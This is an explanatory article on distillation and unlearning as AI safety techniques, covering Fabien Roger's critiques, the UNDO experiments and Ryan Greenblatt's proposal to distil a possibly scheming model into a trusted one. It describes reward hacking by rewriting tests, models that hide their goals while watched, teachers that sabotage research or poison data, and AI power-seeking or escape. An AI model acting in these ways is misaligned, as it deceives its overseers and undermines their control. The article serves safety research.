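# Fabien Roger on distillation as an AI safety technique

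## Background: distillation, unlearning and what Roger has written about them

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies mostly use it to turn an expensive model into a cheaper one. In 2025 some AI safety researchers began exploring whether it could also pass on a model's abilities without its dangerous knowledge or bad dispositions. For example, a developer might train a fresh model on the outputs of a capable model that knows how to make a virus more dangerous, or that picked up a habit of deceiving its users during training.

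Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, came to distillation through work on removing knowledge from models (unlearning). In 2024 he helped show that the usual unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. In June 2025 he commented on a paper that proposed distillation as a solution.

### How distillation works

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

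$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

To distil a model, the developer runs the teacher over a body of text and records its output at each position. The student then runs over the same text, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to bring its output closer to the teacher's. This continues for millions or billions of tokens. The student can start as an older, weaker model or as a network with random weights.

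It matters a good deal what the developer records. Take an invented prompt, "The spare key is under the", and a teacher that gives weight to only three continuations:

| Next token | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 5 | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| flowerpot | 3 | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| gnome | 2 | 4.2% | 14.0% |

If the developer records sampled text, the teacher draws one token at the T = 1 odds, probably "mat", and the student trains on it as the right answer. That pushes "mat" towards certainty and the other two towards zero. Enough draws would average out to the teacher's real odds, but after ten draws there is still a 30 percent chance that "flowerpot" has never come up. If the developer records logits, the student gets the whole column of odds at once. It learns that the flowerpot is a serious candidate even though no text it trained on mentions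 one, which is a problem if the developer wanted to keep the flowerpot secret.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) valued this leakage. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between them carries information about how the classifier generalises. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

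The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and only 14 after they raised a single number, its bias toward answering "3". It had learned everything it knew about threes from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when looking at other digits. This is a toy task, and the researchers tuned the bias on the test set, but the result suggests that removing a topic from the training text may not stop a student from learning about it from its teacher.

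### Hiding knowledge and removing it

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant is to filter unwanted material out of its training data before training starts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (June 2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues called precise filtering impractical at the scale of modern datasets. Two months later, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did it for small models. Their filter used a list of suspect biology terms to flag documents and a small classifier to judge the flagged ones, which together took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. Their models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, held up well against up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on threat-related biology, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards could withstand. The filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. To use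 filtering, a company that discovers the problem in a finished model would have to train a new one from scratch.

Unlearning starts from the finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose (the forget set) and examples of what it should keep (the retain set). The developer then trains the model further until it does badly on the forget set and about as well as before on the retain set.

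A model can perform badly on a subject and still have knowledge of it in its weights. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) may then bring out that knowledge, as may a little extra training by anyone who has downloaded the weights. Researchers check for this with a relearning attack, in which they briefly retrain the model on forbidden material and measure how fast the skill returns. Lee and colleagues count unlearning as robust when the model keeps its wanted abilities and still performs poorly on the forget set after such an attack.

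Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the distinction between hiding and removing an exact form. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the fact if and only if

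$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

that is, if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero. Somebody with complete access to the weights would then have nothing better than a coin toss. If the weights still give the answer away, the procedure has at best made it harder to reach.

### What Deeb and Roger found

Roger studied computer science at École Polytechnique in France, joined the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research in early 2023, and later moved to Anthropic. He wrote the 2024 paper with Aghyad Deeb while at Redwood. He describes his work as "empirical AI safety", and MATS's profile *Fabien Roger* lists its main subjects as AI control (keeping AI systems safe to use even if they work against their users) and models that fake good behaviour during training.

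The result of an ordinary relearning attack is ambiguous, because the retraining may teach the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by using unrelated facts. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man. They made a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on four fifths of them (the set T) and tested it on the remaining fifth (the set V). A model that had lost the facts in V should do no better than guessing, so if its score recovers, the unlearning had not removed them.

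They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model, and four sets of questions: dates of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, and the birthdays of invented people, which they first taught the model. They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference runs training in reverse on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful material and leaves it alone elsewhere. Random incorrect answer trains the model on wrong answers. Because damaging a model in general can also make it forget, the headline results cover only runs that reduced the model's accuracy on the retained material by at most 5 percent.

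All three methods failed to remove knowledge from the model's original training. After retraining on T, the unlearned model's accuracy on V was at least 88 percent of what the original model reached after the same retraining. That ratio overstates the recovery a little, because a model that guesses on four-choice questions scores 25 percent. If the original model had scored 60 percent, a ratio of 88 percent would mean that about four fifths of the knowledge above guesswork had survived. On the historical dates, the supposedly forgotten facts were still recoverable even when RMU was applied strongly enough to lower accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep to 25 percent.

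On the invented birthdays, by contrast, the ratio stayed below 35 percent with gradient difference and with wrong answers, not far above what guessing would give, though RMU again did poorly. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short later round of training are less deeply embedded and easier to erase, and they warn that tests on such facts may make unlearning look better than it is. The first version of their paper missed this difference because some invented names appeared twice in the data with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they cleaned the data, and most of the recovery on that collection disappeared.

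A high score on V shows that the facts were still in the weights, but a low score does not prove that they were removed. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some leaves the others hidden. The test also covers only facts, and it would be hard to extend to a skill such as programming because nobody has an easy way to split one into independent halves.

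After unlearning, retraining a model on some facts can bring back unrelated ones. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that unlearning adds one shared inhibitor covering the whole forbidden subject, and that retraining on any part of the subject removes it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning in Llama 3.1 8B mostly shifts the model's internal activity along the few directions in which it varies most, and that retraining restores those directions fastest. This finding is compatible with the shared-inhibitor hypothesis.

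Xiao and colleagues also reran Deeb and Roger's test on hacking questions. RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6 percent to 28.7, and retraining raised it back to 54.6. With their best combination of newer techniques, which barely reduced general knowledge, accuracy fell to 25.9 percent and retraining raised it only to 31.6. The 2024 conclusion therefore still holds for RMU but looks less certain for unlearning in general, although this evidence comes from one small model and one kind of attack. A survey from July 2026, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still repeats the more pessimistic conclusion of Łucki and colleagues that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge. Without changing any weights, that team brought an unlearned model's biology score back to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 before unlearning.

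### Roger's case for real removal

Roger did not conclude from the 2024 results that anyone should give up. In a post that accompanied the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, he argued that true removal was possible and would be worth a lot. (The post's summary of the results predates the birthday correction and is too sweeping on that point.)

Although misuse is the obvious reason to remove knowledge from a model, most of the post is about AI systems that might themselves try to seize power. Such a system would need to know virology if it meant to threaten people with a pathogen. It would also need to know who runs the company that built it, what is going on outside, which software vulnerabilities and persuasion techniques it could use, and even that a misaligned AI might gain by pretending to be aligned. Roger would remove all this from most models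 and leave the relevant parts in those whose job requires them, such as models that work on cybersecurity. Some of it, especially biology, is very hard to work out from nothing. A model could rediscover much of the rest with enough thinking time, so removing it helps mainly if somebody also monitors the model's written reasoning. Roger favors the approach because a developer can check it. The test with T and V is a fairly direct measurement, and other ways of limiting what knowledge an AI can draw on have nothing comparable.

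Roger saw three ways to achieve this, none of which was distillation. First, a developer could mix false facts into the training documents until the model cannot tell them from true ones. He said a model would find it hard to break out of a data centre if 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it knew about were fake. But the simplest version of this had already failed in the paper, and he worried about users receiving the falsehoods, and about a company that lies to its AI systems and later wants them to believe its promises. Second, interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, might one day find a way to reverse memorisation, though he had no specific proposal. Third, a developer could filter the training data, but he worried that a large model might guess what was removed, and that the developer would have to filter correctly the first time because small trial runs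 do not fully predict a large one.

Roger also described limits to removing knowledge from a model. Removal cannot stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, as when a student's security exercise and a criminal's attack require the same skills. It also cannot stop a model from rediscovering a fact or using one that appears in its prompt. He expected rediscovery to become easier as models improve, so he did not think removal would reduce the danger from radically superintelligent systems.

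One commenter thought the test too strict. Even if every trace of Harry Potter were removed from a model, the commenter suggested, a hole of the same shape might remain, and a little retraining would fill it. Roger answered that a hole so easy to fill would give little confidence that an attacker, or a misaligned model, could not fill it too. That seems right for safety purposes, whether or not it is a good definition of forgetting. Roger worried more that a model could pass the test while keeping dangerous knowledge behind a password, which would be possible if someone found a way to make models resist retraining. He thought such resistance hopeless against an attacker with full access to the weights and decent resources, and the test depends on his being right about that.

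### Who wrote what in June 2025

Eight months later, on 13 June 2025, Lee and colleagues presented their paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They proposed a method that Roger's list had not included, which was to apply unlearning to a model and then distil it into a student with random starting weights. Roger was not a co-author, but in a series of comments under the post he asked how far the method really differs from data filtering.

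On 19 June Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a former colleague of Roger's, published the essay *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. It is mainly about bad dispositions and only in passing about knowledge. Greenblatt had written a first version before the paper appeared, and noted that its authors had reached the idea independently. Roger had no part in writing the essay.

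## Removing knowledge: the unlearn-then-distill experiments and Roger's objections

Most unlearning methods train a model to act as if it had never seen the forbidden material. Lee and colleagues, working in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, first asked what a developer would gain if that training succeeded perfectly. They found that a model that acted this way perfectly could still relearn the material quickly, and they used this to argue for distillation.

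### A perfect imitation that still relearns

The team trained small models from scratch so they would know exactly what data each was trained on. For the language task, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the language to forget. For the arithmetic task, they trained a model with 300 million parameters on English text mixed with equations and short word problems. The goal was for it to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. For each task, they also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design whose training data excluded the material to be forgotten.

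They then took the model that had seen everything and trained it to copy the oracle's probabilities, on forbidden text as well as permitted text. The training minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the oracle's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two are equal for every token, and training brought it close to zero. A second student, which started from random weights, also learned to copy the oracle closely.

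The team then retrained all three models, which had nearly the same outputs, on the forbidden material. The student previously trained on Korean relearned it quickly. The random student and the oracle learned it slowly, at about the same rate. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

Since the outputs matched, the difference had to be in the weights. Deeb and Roger had shown that three particular unlearning methods fail. If the oracle result holds for larger models, it casts doubt on every method, current or future, that works by correcting a finished model's outputs.

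### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who had an oracle would use it directly, so the practical question was whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead. In the method that Lee and colleagues call Unlearn-and-Distill, a student that starts with random weights is trained to copy the unlearned model's outputs on the original pretraining text, including the Korean.

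The team tried gradient difference, RMU and a third method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token equal probability on forbidden text. MaxEnt suppressed Korean almost completely. The probability that the model typically gave to the correct next Korean token fell from about 3 percent to about four in a million, while the figure for English only slipped from 0.72 to 0.68 percent. (These are conversions from the average losses in the paper.)

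Unlearned models relearned the removed knowledge quickly, as expected, but their distilled students took much longer, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was already poor before distillation. That teacher got 62 percent of the permitted problems right, down from 87.5 percent before unlearning, and still solved 6.8 percent of the forbidden ones. The MaxEnt teacher solved 80 percent of the permitted problems and 1.3 percent of the forbidden ones.

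The test was demanding, since the attacker had 500 training steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic, and the team reported the best result from ten learning rates. Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, later pointed out that even the arithmetic oracle reached 50 percent on multiplication and division under this attack. The multiplication problems only went up to 20 times 20, which makes this less surprising. But it means that these experiments measure how much of a head start a model has over one that never learned the material, and a student can do well on them even if it can still be taught the material.

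The paper's main practical argument was that its method needs far fewer labels than filtering. Filtering requires labelling every document in the training data, whereas the unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01 percent of it. The student received the rest of the text unlabelled.

### UNDO

Distilling into random weights means training a whole model again. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is an attempt to pay for only part of that. The developer damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation, with the undamaged version as teacher. The damage follows the formula

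$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to throw away, and $\beta$ scales the noise. At $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and receives noise at 6 percent of the usual starting size. At $\alpha = \beta = 1$ nothing of the old model is left, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

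Repair continued until the student regained 95 percent of its teacher's performance on the permitted material, or had gone through the pretraining data once. More damage made the student more robust but took longer to repair. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough to help on Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The noise mattered much less than the shrinking. In the final abstract, Lee and colleagues report that the strongest setting matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

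The evidence from a real model is weaker. The team applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and tested it on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. UNDO made the model slower to relearn both subjects. But even at a low $\alpha$ of 0.25, it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 55 percent to 49 percent. The score fell to 37 percent at 0.35 and to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, at 0.6, the setting the team had used for its comparisons on the toy tasks.

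UNDO clearly beat earlier methods on the toy tasks but roughly tied with them on Gemma. Lee and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to the repair stage. They didn't have Gemma's original training data and could distill on only 300 million tokens, compared with the 2 trillion Google had used for training. This explanation is plausible, and a large company could test it.

### Is this data filtering by another route?

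In his first comment under the post, Roger said he liked the idea and disagreed with readers who called it obvious. He said that people who work on unlearning, including himself, don't usually consider anything that looks like training from scratch.

His objection was about what the unlearning step contributes. As he understood RMU, it teaches a model to produce noise when the text looks harmful and to behave normally otherwise. If so, the student is learning from a target that anyone could build without RMU:

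$$\text{target}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{noise} & \text{if } h(x)=1\\ p(x) & \text{if } h(x)=0\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $p(x)$ is the original model's probabilities for the next token, and $h(x)$ is the output of a harmfulness classifier that RMU has in effect hidden inside the model. Roger proposed making the classifier explicit by labelling a small amount of data and training a classifier on it. The developer would then distil the original model, either skipping the tokens the classifier flags or replacing the teacher's output on them with noise. He guessed that RMU's main benefit was to save computation by using one model as both classifier and teacher, and he thought there were better ways to do this, such as training a small classifying layer on top of the teacher.

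Addie Foote, another of the authors, replied that the student learns from the teacher's predictions and not from the text, so harmless text can leak. Suppose a company has data centres in two places and wants a model to forget the first. The developer removes every sentence that mentions it. A harmless sentence about the second data centre remains, and when the teacher reaches the words "is in", it gives high probability to both places. The student learns both. (This is the problem of the flowerpot and the spare key again.)

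Foote also had some evidence from a preliminary experiment with TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The team filtered the forbidden stories out of the distillation text but did not change the teacher, and the student still learned the forbidden material. The same procedure worked on English and Korean, presumably because a teacher rarely predicts Korean when given English text.

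That experiment counts against Roger's scheme, but unlearn-then-distill also had trouble on TinyStories. A student distilled from a small teacher that had unlearned stories involving trees was still vulnerable to relearning. So both approaches can pass on forbidden knowledge when it is closely mixed with permitted material.

Roger accepted that distilling from an untouched teacher could leak, but he doubted that RMU fixes this. If an RMU model changes its predictions only where it detects harm, then it would either detect harm in the data-centre sentence, which an explicit classifier could also have done, or reveal both places as the original model would. He was about 60 percent sure of this and asked whether the team had tested it, which they had not. Foote guessed that small changes in the probabilities on harmless text matter a good deal, and mentioned that RMU had done worse than the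 other methods on arithmetic. Roger said he would have guessed the opposite.

The arithmetic result doesn't settle much, because the RMU teacher was worse from the start. "Otherwise unchanged" is the wrong description of that model, since its accuracy on the problems it was supposed to keep solving fell by more than 25 percentage points. But addition and multiplication problems look alike, and a classifier that confused them would cause the same damage. The deciding experiment would be to distil one student from an RMU model and another from the original model with an explicit filter, then attack both.

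Lee defended the method on other grounds. He argued that because unlearning works on behaviour, a developer can wait until a harmful ability appears, suppress it, check the result, try again if necessary, and pay for distillation only once the suppression has worked. With filtering, the developer doesn't know the effect until the new model has finished training. Lee added that harmful abilities can also come from combinations of harmless-looking facts, which no filter would flag, and that unlearning needs labels for only 0.01 percent of the data, while filtering needs them for all of it.

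Roger had a good answer on labels. His classifier would also learn from a small labelled sample and then label the rest, which the unlearned model does implicitly. He was less sure about trial and error. Because unlearning is shallow, he said, a teacher that refuses to help with a bioweapon may still make informative predictions on the relevant pretraining text. The developer would have to check whether the teacher's predictions on that text are noise, and would learn about as much from this as from checking whether a classifier flags the text.

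A filter would miss pieces of information that look harmless separately but are harmful in combination. However, an unlearned teacher may well pass on the same pieces, and the student could then combine them itself. Unlearn-and-Distill has an advantage here only if the unlearning also changes what the teacher predicts on those pieces.

### The circuit-breaker precedent

Roger had interpreted another method the same way a year earlier, and his forecast about it was wrong. Circuit breakers, published in 2024, train a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it is about to produce something harmful. Roger thought the only plausible interpretation was that the model classifies the text as harmful or not, then disrupts its activity if it is. He gave a 70 percent chance that a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, would match or beat circuit breakers when trained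 on the same data.

About a month later the circuit-breaker team released its code and a comparison with probes. The probes beat the team's older baselines but did significantly worse than circuit breakers. Roger spent a day running his own experiments, judged the probe results fair, marked his prediction as false, and wrote that he was slightly worse at predicting machine-learning results than he had thought. He still expected probes tuned as carefully as the team's own method to perform about as well as circuit breakers.

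One of the researchers behind RMU told Roger in 2024 that they had come to see it as closer to a circuit breaker than to thorough unlearning, which supports his account of how RMU works. But his forecast failed, so even if he is right about the mechanism, he was wrong to expect a simple classifier to work as well as RMU. His June 2025 proposal depends on a similar substitution.

Roger has better evidence on compute. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which he co-wrote with Cunningham, Peng and others, describes jailbreak detectors built from computations that a model already performs. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the model's size, with almost no extra compute. Retraining only the model's last layer worked better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. Detecting jailbreaks is a different task from sorting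 pretraining tokens, but this is the kind of compute saving Roger had in mind.

### What partial robustness costs

Roger called the UNDO results underwhelming, for reasons that involve both computation and robustness. Training a model from scratch on filtered data counts as 100 units of computation, and that model's robustness counts as 100 percent. The robustness of unlearning alone counts as 0 percent.

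| Procedure | Units of computation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning alone | close to 0 | 0% |
| What Roger had hoped for | 1 | nearly 100% |
| UNDO, moderate damage | about 30 | 50% |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60 to 80 | about 100% |
| Training from scratch on filtered data | 100 | 100% |

Roger called using 30 units to get half the benefit "brutally expensive". Lee answered that nobody had previously achieved even partial robustness, however many units they used, and that such a strong attack made UNDO look worse than it was. Roger agreed with both points. He would even have bet that UNDO makes a model harder to jailbreak at 1 unit, but the team had run no experiments at that level.

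The figure of 30 units may be too high. One commenter had expected a full distillation to take about a tenth as much compute as pretraining, but in these experiments it took about the same amount. This also surprised the researchers, who suggested that they might have distilled at the wrong temperature, or trained their original models too briefly and so underestimated the compute needed to train from scratch. If a full distillation took 10 units and UNDO's compute shrank in proportion, 50 percent robustness would take about 3. That is still more than Roger's 1, but no longer absurd. Nobody has shown that the compute needed shrinks like this in a large model.

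At first Roger thought no company would want the middle of this range. At 50 units, UNDO is not much cheaper than an ordinary distillation, it adds risk to a very expensive operation, and the model it produces is less robust. He partly changed his mind after another participant pointed out that companies do filter data and find it costly to iterate on the filtering. A run at 10 units could serve as a rehearsal for a full distillation, which he said made UNDO much more relevant than he had thought.

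He also expected better methods to follow. UNDO damages every weight equally, and he guessed that noise aimed at the right places could bring near-complete robustness for 1 unit. Lee thought this might work for facts, which often sit in a small part of a network, but was less hopeful about something as broad as deception. Roger also suggested using unlearning during pretraining, by rewarding the model for bad predictions on harmful tokens instead of skipping them. Someone in the thread vaguely remembered that this harms a model's general abilities but gave no reference, and the thread didn't discuss the idea further.

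### The dispute after June 2025

In November 2025 Lee published a more pessimistic personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He now doubted that anyone could make a finished model robustly forget something with little compute. He argued that networks don't store abilities separately, so removing one means rebuilding whatever structure supported it, and the compute needed depends on how much has to change. He thought that enough damage to the model is necessary for robust removal but doesn't guarantee it. In his view, two approaches work: never training the model on the material, or damaging the model badly enough and then repairing it. He recommended distillation because companies already do it for other reasons, so they would do part of the rebuilding anyway.

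So Lee and Roger now disagree more about how much computation robust unlearning requires than they did in June. Lee suspects that robust unlearning with little computation may be an incoherent goal, while Roger had bet on near-complete robustness for 1 percent of the computation. The 2026 results of Xiao and colleagues, whose unlearned model regained little after retraining, somewhat support Roger's view. But Lee's claim concerns a determined adversary, so he could reasonably wait for harsher tests.

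In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues considerably weakened the claim that filtering is impractical. Their filter needed little compute and was close to what Roger had described, but their models learned directly from the filtered text, with no teacher, so the leak in Foote's data-centre example could not occur. Training on filtered text looks like the better choice for a company that knows beforehand what it wants to leave out. Unlearn-and-Distill remains attractive to a company that finds the problem in a finished model, especially if it already planned to distil that model.

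Lee's post also mentions a third option, designing a model from the start so that specific knowledge can be removed later. In gradient routing, the developer sets aside a small share of the network's parameters and trains the network so that only those parameters store knowledge of the forbidden subject. Lee was particularly excited about a newer method of this kind called Selective Gradient Masking. As with filtering, the developer has to decide what to remove before training begins.

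## Removing misalignment: Ryan Greenblatt's proposal

Unlearning needs a forget set, which is hard to assemble for a bad disposition. A developer can collect documents about viruses to remove a model's knowledge of them. But a scheming model, one that pursues hidden goals while pretending to be aligned, behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching, so the developer may have no examples of scheming to train against. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposes leaving the suspect model as it is and moving its abilities into a weaker, trusted model. The developer would train the weaker model to imitate the strong one on carefully chosen work.

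Greenblatt considers a teacher that could automate a substantial part of the work inside an AI company, but that its developer fears is seriously misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with the developer's. The student would have about as many parameters as the teacher and recover nearly all of its abilities. It would learn only from the teacher's trajectories, the full records of what the teacher wrote and did on each task. Greenblatt excludes methods that copy the teacher's internal activity or reuse its weights, because they would lose much of the safety benefit.

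### Why the developer can choose the data

While building the strong model, the developer has to use whatever data and tasks make it strong. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If some of the tasks also teach bad habits, dropping them may make the model weaker. Once the strong model exists, it can demonstrate its abilities with little compute on any tasks the developer picks. The developer can then avoid tasks that bring out bad behaviour and discard suspicious attempts.

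The compute needed for distillation depends on how much the student has to learn. It is small when the student is the teacher's own base model, the version pretrained to predict text but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Greenblatt expects distillation to reproduce the results of reinforcement learning with a tiny fraction of the original compute. One likely reason is that a 10,000-token attempt scored only as pass or fail gives reinforcement learning at most one bit of information, while a student that imitates a successful attempt gets a target at every token. The plan also requires that the base model is not already misaligned. Greenblatt thought this was a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than those of mid-2025.

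Replacing pretraining as well is less certain to be worthwhile. Greenblatt expected it to take less computation than the original training, but didn't know whether a developer could match GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, with a fifth of the computation. Lee and colleagues' small experiments showed no such saving, so his caution seems right. The saving might be larger for a developer that needs only some of the teacher's abilities.

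If distillation takes few resources, the developer can try it repeatedly and improve the recipe. This works only if the developer has some evidence of whether each attempt succeeded, which is hard to get for scheming.

### The reward-hacking example

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to program, and the model often earns its score by reward hacking, for example by rewriting the tests its code is supposed to pass. The company worries that so much rewarded cheating has turned the model into a schemer. It can't discard the cheating attempts, because they make up a large share of the data and many also contain real programming that the model learns from. It also can't rely on a filter during this training, because any hack the filter misses earns a reward and becomes more common.

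So the company lets the training finish, then fine-tunes the model to stop hacking on one set of tasks, which may take few examples. This might not remove the scheming, since a schemer could behave well on those tasks and keep its plans. The company has the tuned model work through the tasks, removes any trajectories in which it still cheats, and trains the old base model to imitate the rest. Filtering is easier than before because the tuned model is no longer learning to get past the filter. If the scheming came from rewarded cheating, the newly trained model might not become a schemer, since its training data contains almost no cheating.

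Removing almost all of the cheating still leaves some in the student's training data. If the teacher produces a million trajectories, tuning has cut cheating to 1 percent of them, and the filter catches nine in ten of those, the student still trains on a thousand trajectories with cheating. Greenblatt gives no figure for how many would be too many.

Greenblatt notes that the plan resembles Unlearn-and-Distill, with cheating in place of dangerous knowledge. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a deliberately minimal testbed for reward hacking, provides some support for the filtering step. Its results favour filtering the student's data by true reward (whether the teacher really solved the problem). But a developer can only filter this way where it can check the real answer, and for a long research project it often can't.

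The example also assumes that reward hacking leads to scheming, which it doesn't necessarily do. Greenblatt co-wrote a June 2026 post on this possibility, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. If a model schemes for some other reason, removing the hacks from its student's data may not help.

### One schemer or many

Greenblatt also hoped, more speculatively, that the student might become a predictor that imitates different agents on different occasions, even if reinforcement learning had turned the original model into one coherent agent with one hidden plan. The student learns only from that agent's behavior on the chosen tasks, and many different agents would behave the same way there.

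This could be an improvement even if every agent in the range were a schemer, because they would not all follow the same strategy. One might wait for a nearly perfect opportunity while another tried something clumsy and got caught, which would warn the developer. A schemer that the student merely predicts would also have no direct control over the network's internal activity, and might be unable to resist further training the way a coherent schemer could.

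The developer could then try to remove the scheming by training the student to imitate humans or a weaker, trusted model, so that predicting a schemer no longer helps, and then using a little reinforcement learning to recover the lost performance. But the student already knows how to imitate a very capable schemer, and rewarding capability might bring the scheming back. To reduce this risk, Greenblatt suggests labelling the suspect teacher's trajectories and the trusted ones differently during distillation, then doing the reinforcement learning only under the trusted label.

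Greenblatt acknowledged that the proposal fails if the student matches the teacher so closely that it also predicts the hidden plan. The risk seems considerable, because recovering nearly all of the teacher's abilities could take a huge number of trajectories, and each one narrows the range of agents that fit the data. Greenblatt thought researchers could study parts of the idea experimentally.

### How the proposal could fail

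Some bad trajectories may be too subtle to catch. Greenblatt imagines layers of checking, from a cheap AI pass over everything to human judgment. But if the student is to do alignment research, the data may have to include alignment research, and a scheming teacher could sabotage it in ways reviewers miss. The student might copy the sabotage or generalise from it to something worse. The teacher might also poison the data with examples that contain no bad action.

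When subtle trajectories are the only problem, Greenblatt suggested questioning the student during training. The student starts out honest but too weak to recognise the sabotage, and by the end it understands the sabotage but may lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands and would still tell the truth. However, it might just give the answer a human would expect, which is a problem for any method of this kind. Greenblatt thought that even a method that worked well would probably not convince sceptics on its own, because the supporting argument would be long and hard to check. Showing them a trajectory that people could recognise as sabotage would be much more persuasive.

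Perfectly clean data would not help if the student could reconstruct the teacher from it. A large collection of trajectories contains a lot of information about the network that produced it, and training on it might give the student a similar internal structure with similar faults. Greenblatt called this plausible in 2025. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* later supported the idea, finding that removing every prompt and response that mentions a trait doesn't generally prevent a student from acquiring it.

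Greenblatt thought the situation might be "basically hopeless" if scheming results from the kinds of solution neural networks tend to learn, rather than from the training data. Training any smart model until it appears to perform well would then tend to produce a schemer, so a student trained to perform as well as the teacher would probably become one too.

The method could also become less useful if models come to do more of their thinking in neuralese, internal numbers that people cannot read. A student trained only on the teacher's text would then have to reconstruct more reasoning that the text does not show. If neuralese also meant that misalignment arose during pretraining, the developer would have to replace that expensive part of training as well as the cheap part.

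Greenblatt called the whole family of techniques "mildly to moderately promising". He thought their low cost might make them surprisingly practical, but found it hard to reason about how well they would work. His assessment seems fair for reward hacking, where the developer knows which behavior to keep out of the data. The essay offers much less for dealing with a model that schemes for unknown reasons.

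### Other uses

The same control over data could limit what a student knows. In the extreme, a developer might produce a capable model with very little explicit knowledge of AI, even if removing that knowledge from the teacher's own training would have made the teacher too weak. The student could still work some of it out, or infer it from how the teacher approaches problems. Greenblatt thought this would combine well with training the student on false facts, an idea Roger had explored in 2024. If most of a student's true knowledge also comes from synthetic documents, the false facts are harder to pick out.

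If distillation took little compute, it would also help researchers find out why a model behaves as it does. They could repeat a distillation without one part of the data and see whether a behaviour changes. Greenblatt thought researchers could already use this method to study how reward hacking generalises.

### The double bind

In May 2026 Alek Westover and four colleagues at Redwood Research argued that distilling a misaligned model could be useful whether or not the misalignment carried over. Pan, Westover and others called this the distillation double bind in a post of 18 June. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) followed with experiments in October, in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*.

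The developer distils a suspect model (the teacher) into a weaker model that it trusts (the student). If the misalignment transfers, the student may be worse than the teacher at hiding it, and examining the student gives indirect evidence about the teacher. If it does not transfer, the student becomes more capable and the developer can still trust it. The student could then do sensitive work in the teacher's place or help monitor the teacher.

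The June post's subtitle says that distillation "either transfers misalignment or it doesn't". That is true by logic alone, but neither benefit follows from it. A student can turn out in more than two ways:

| What the student inherits | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| Misalignment, but too little skill to hide it | Evidence about the teacher |
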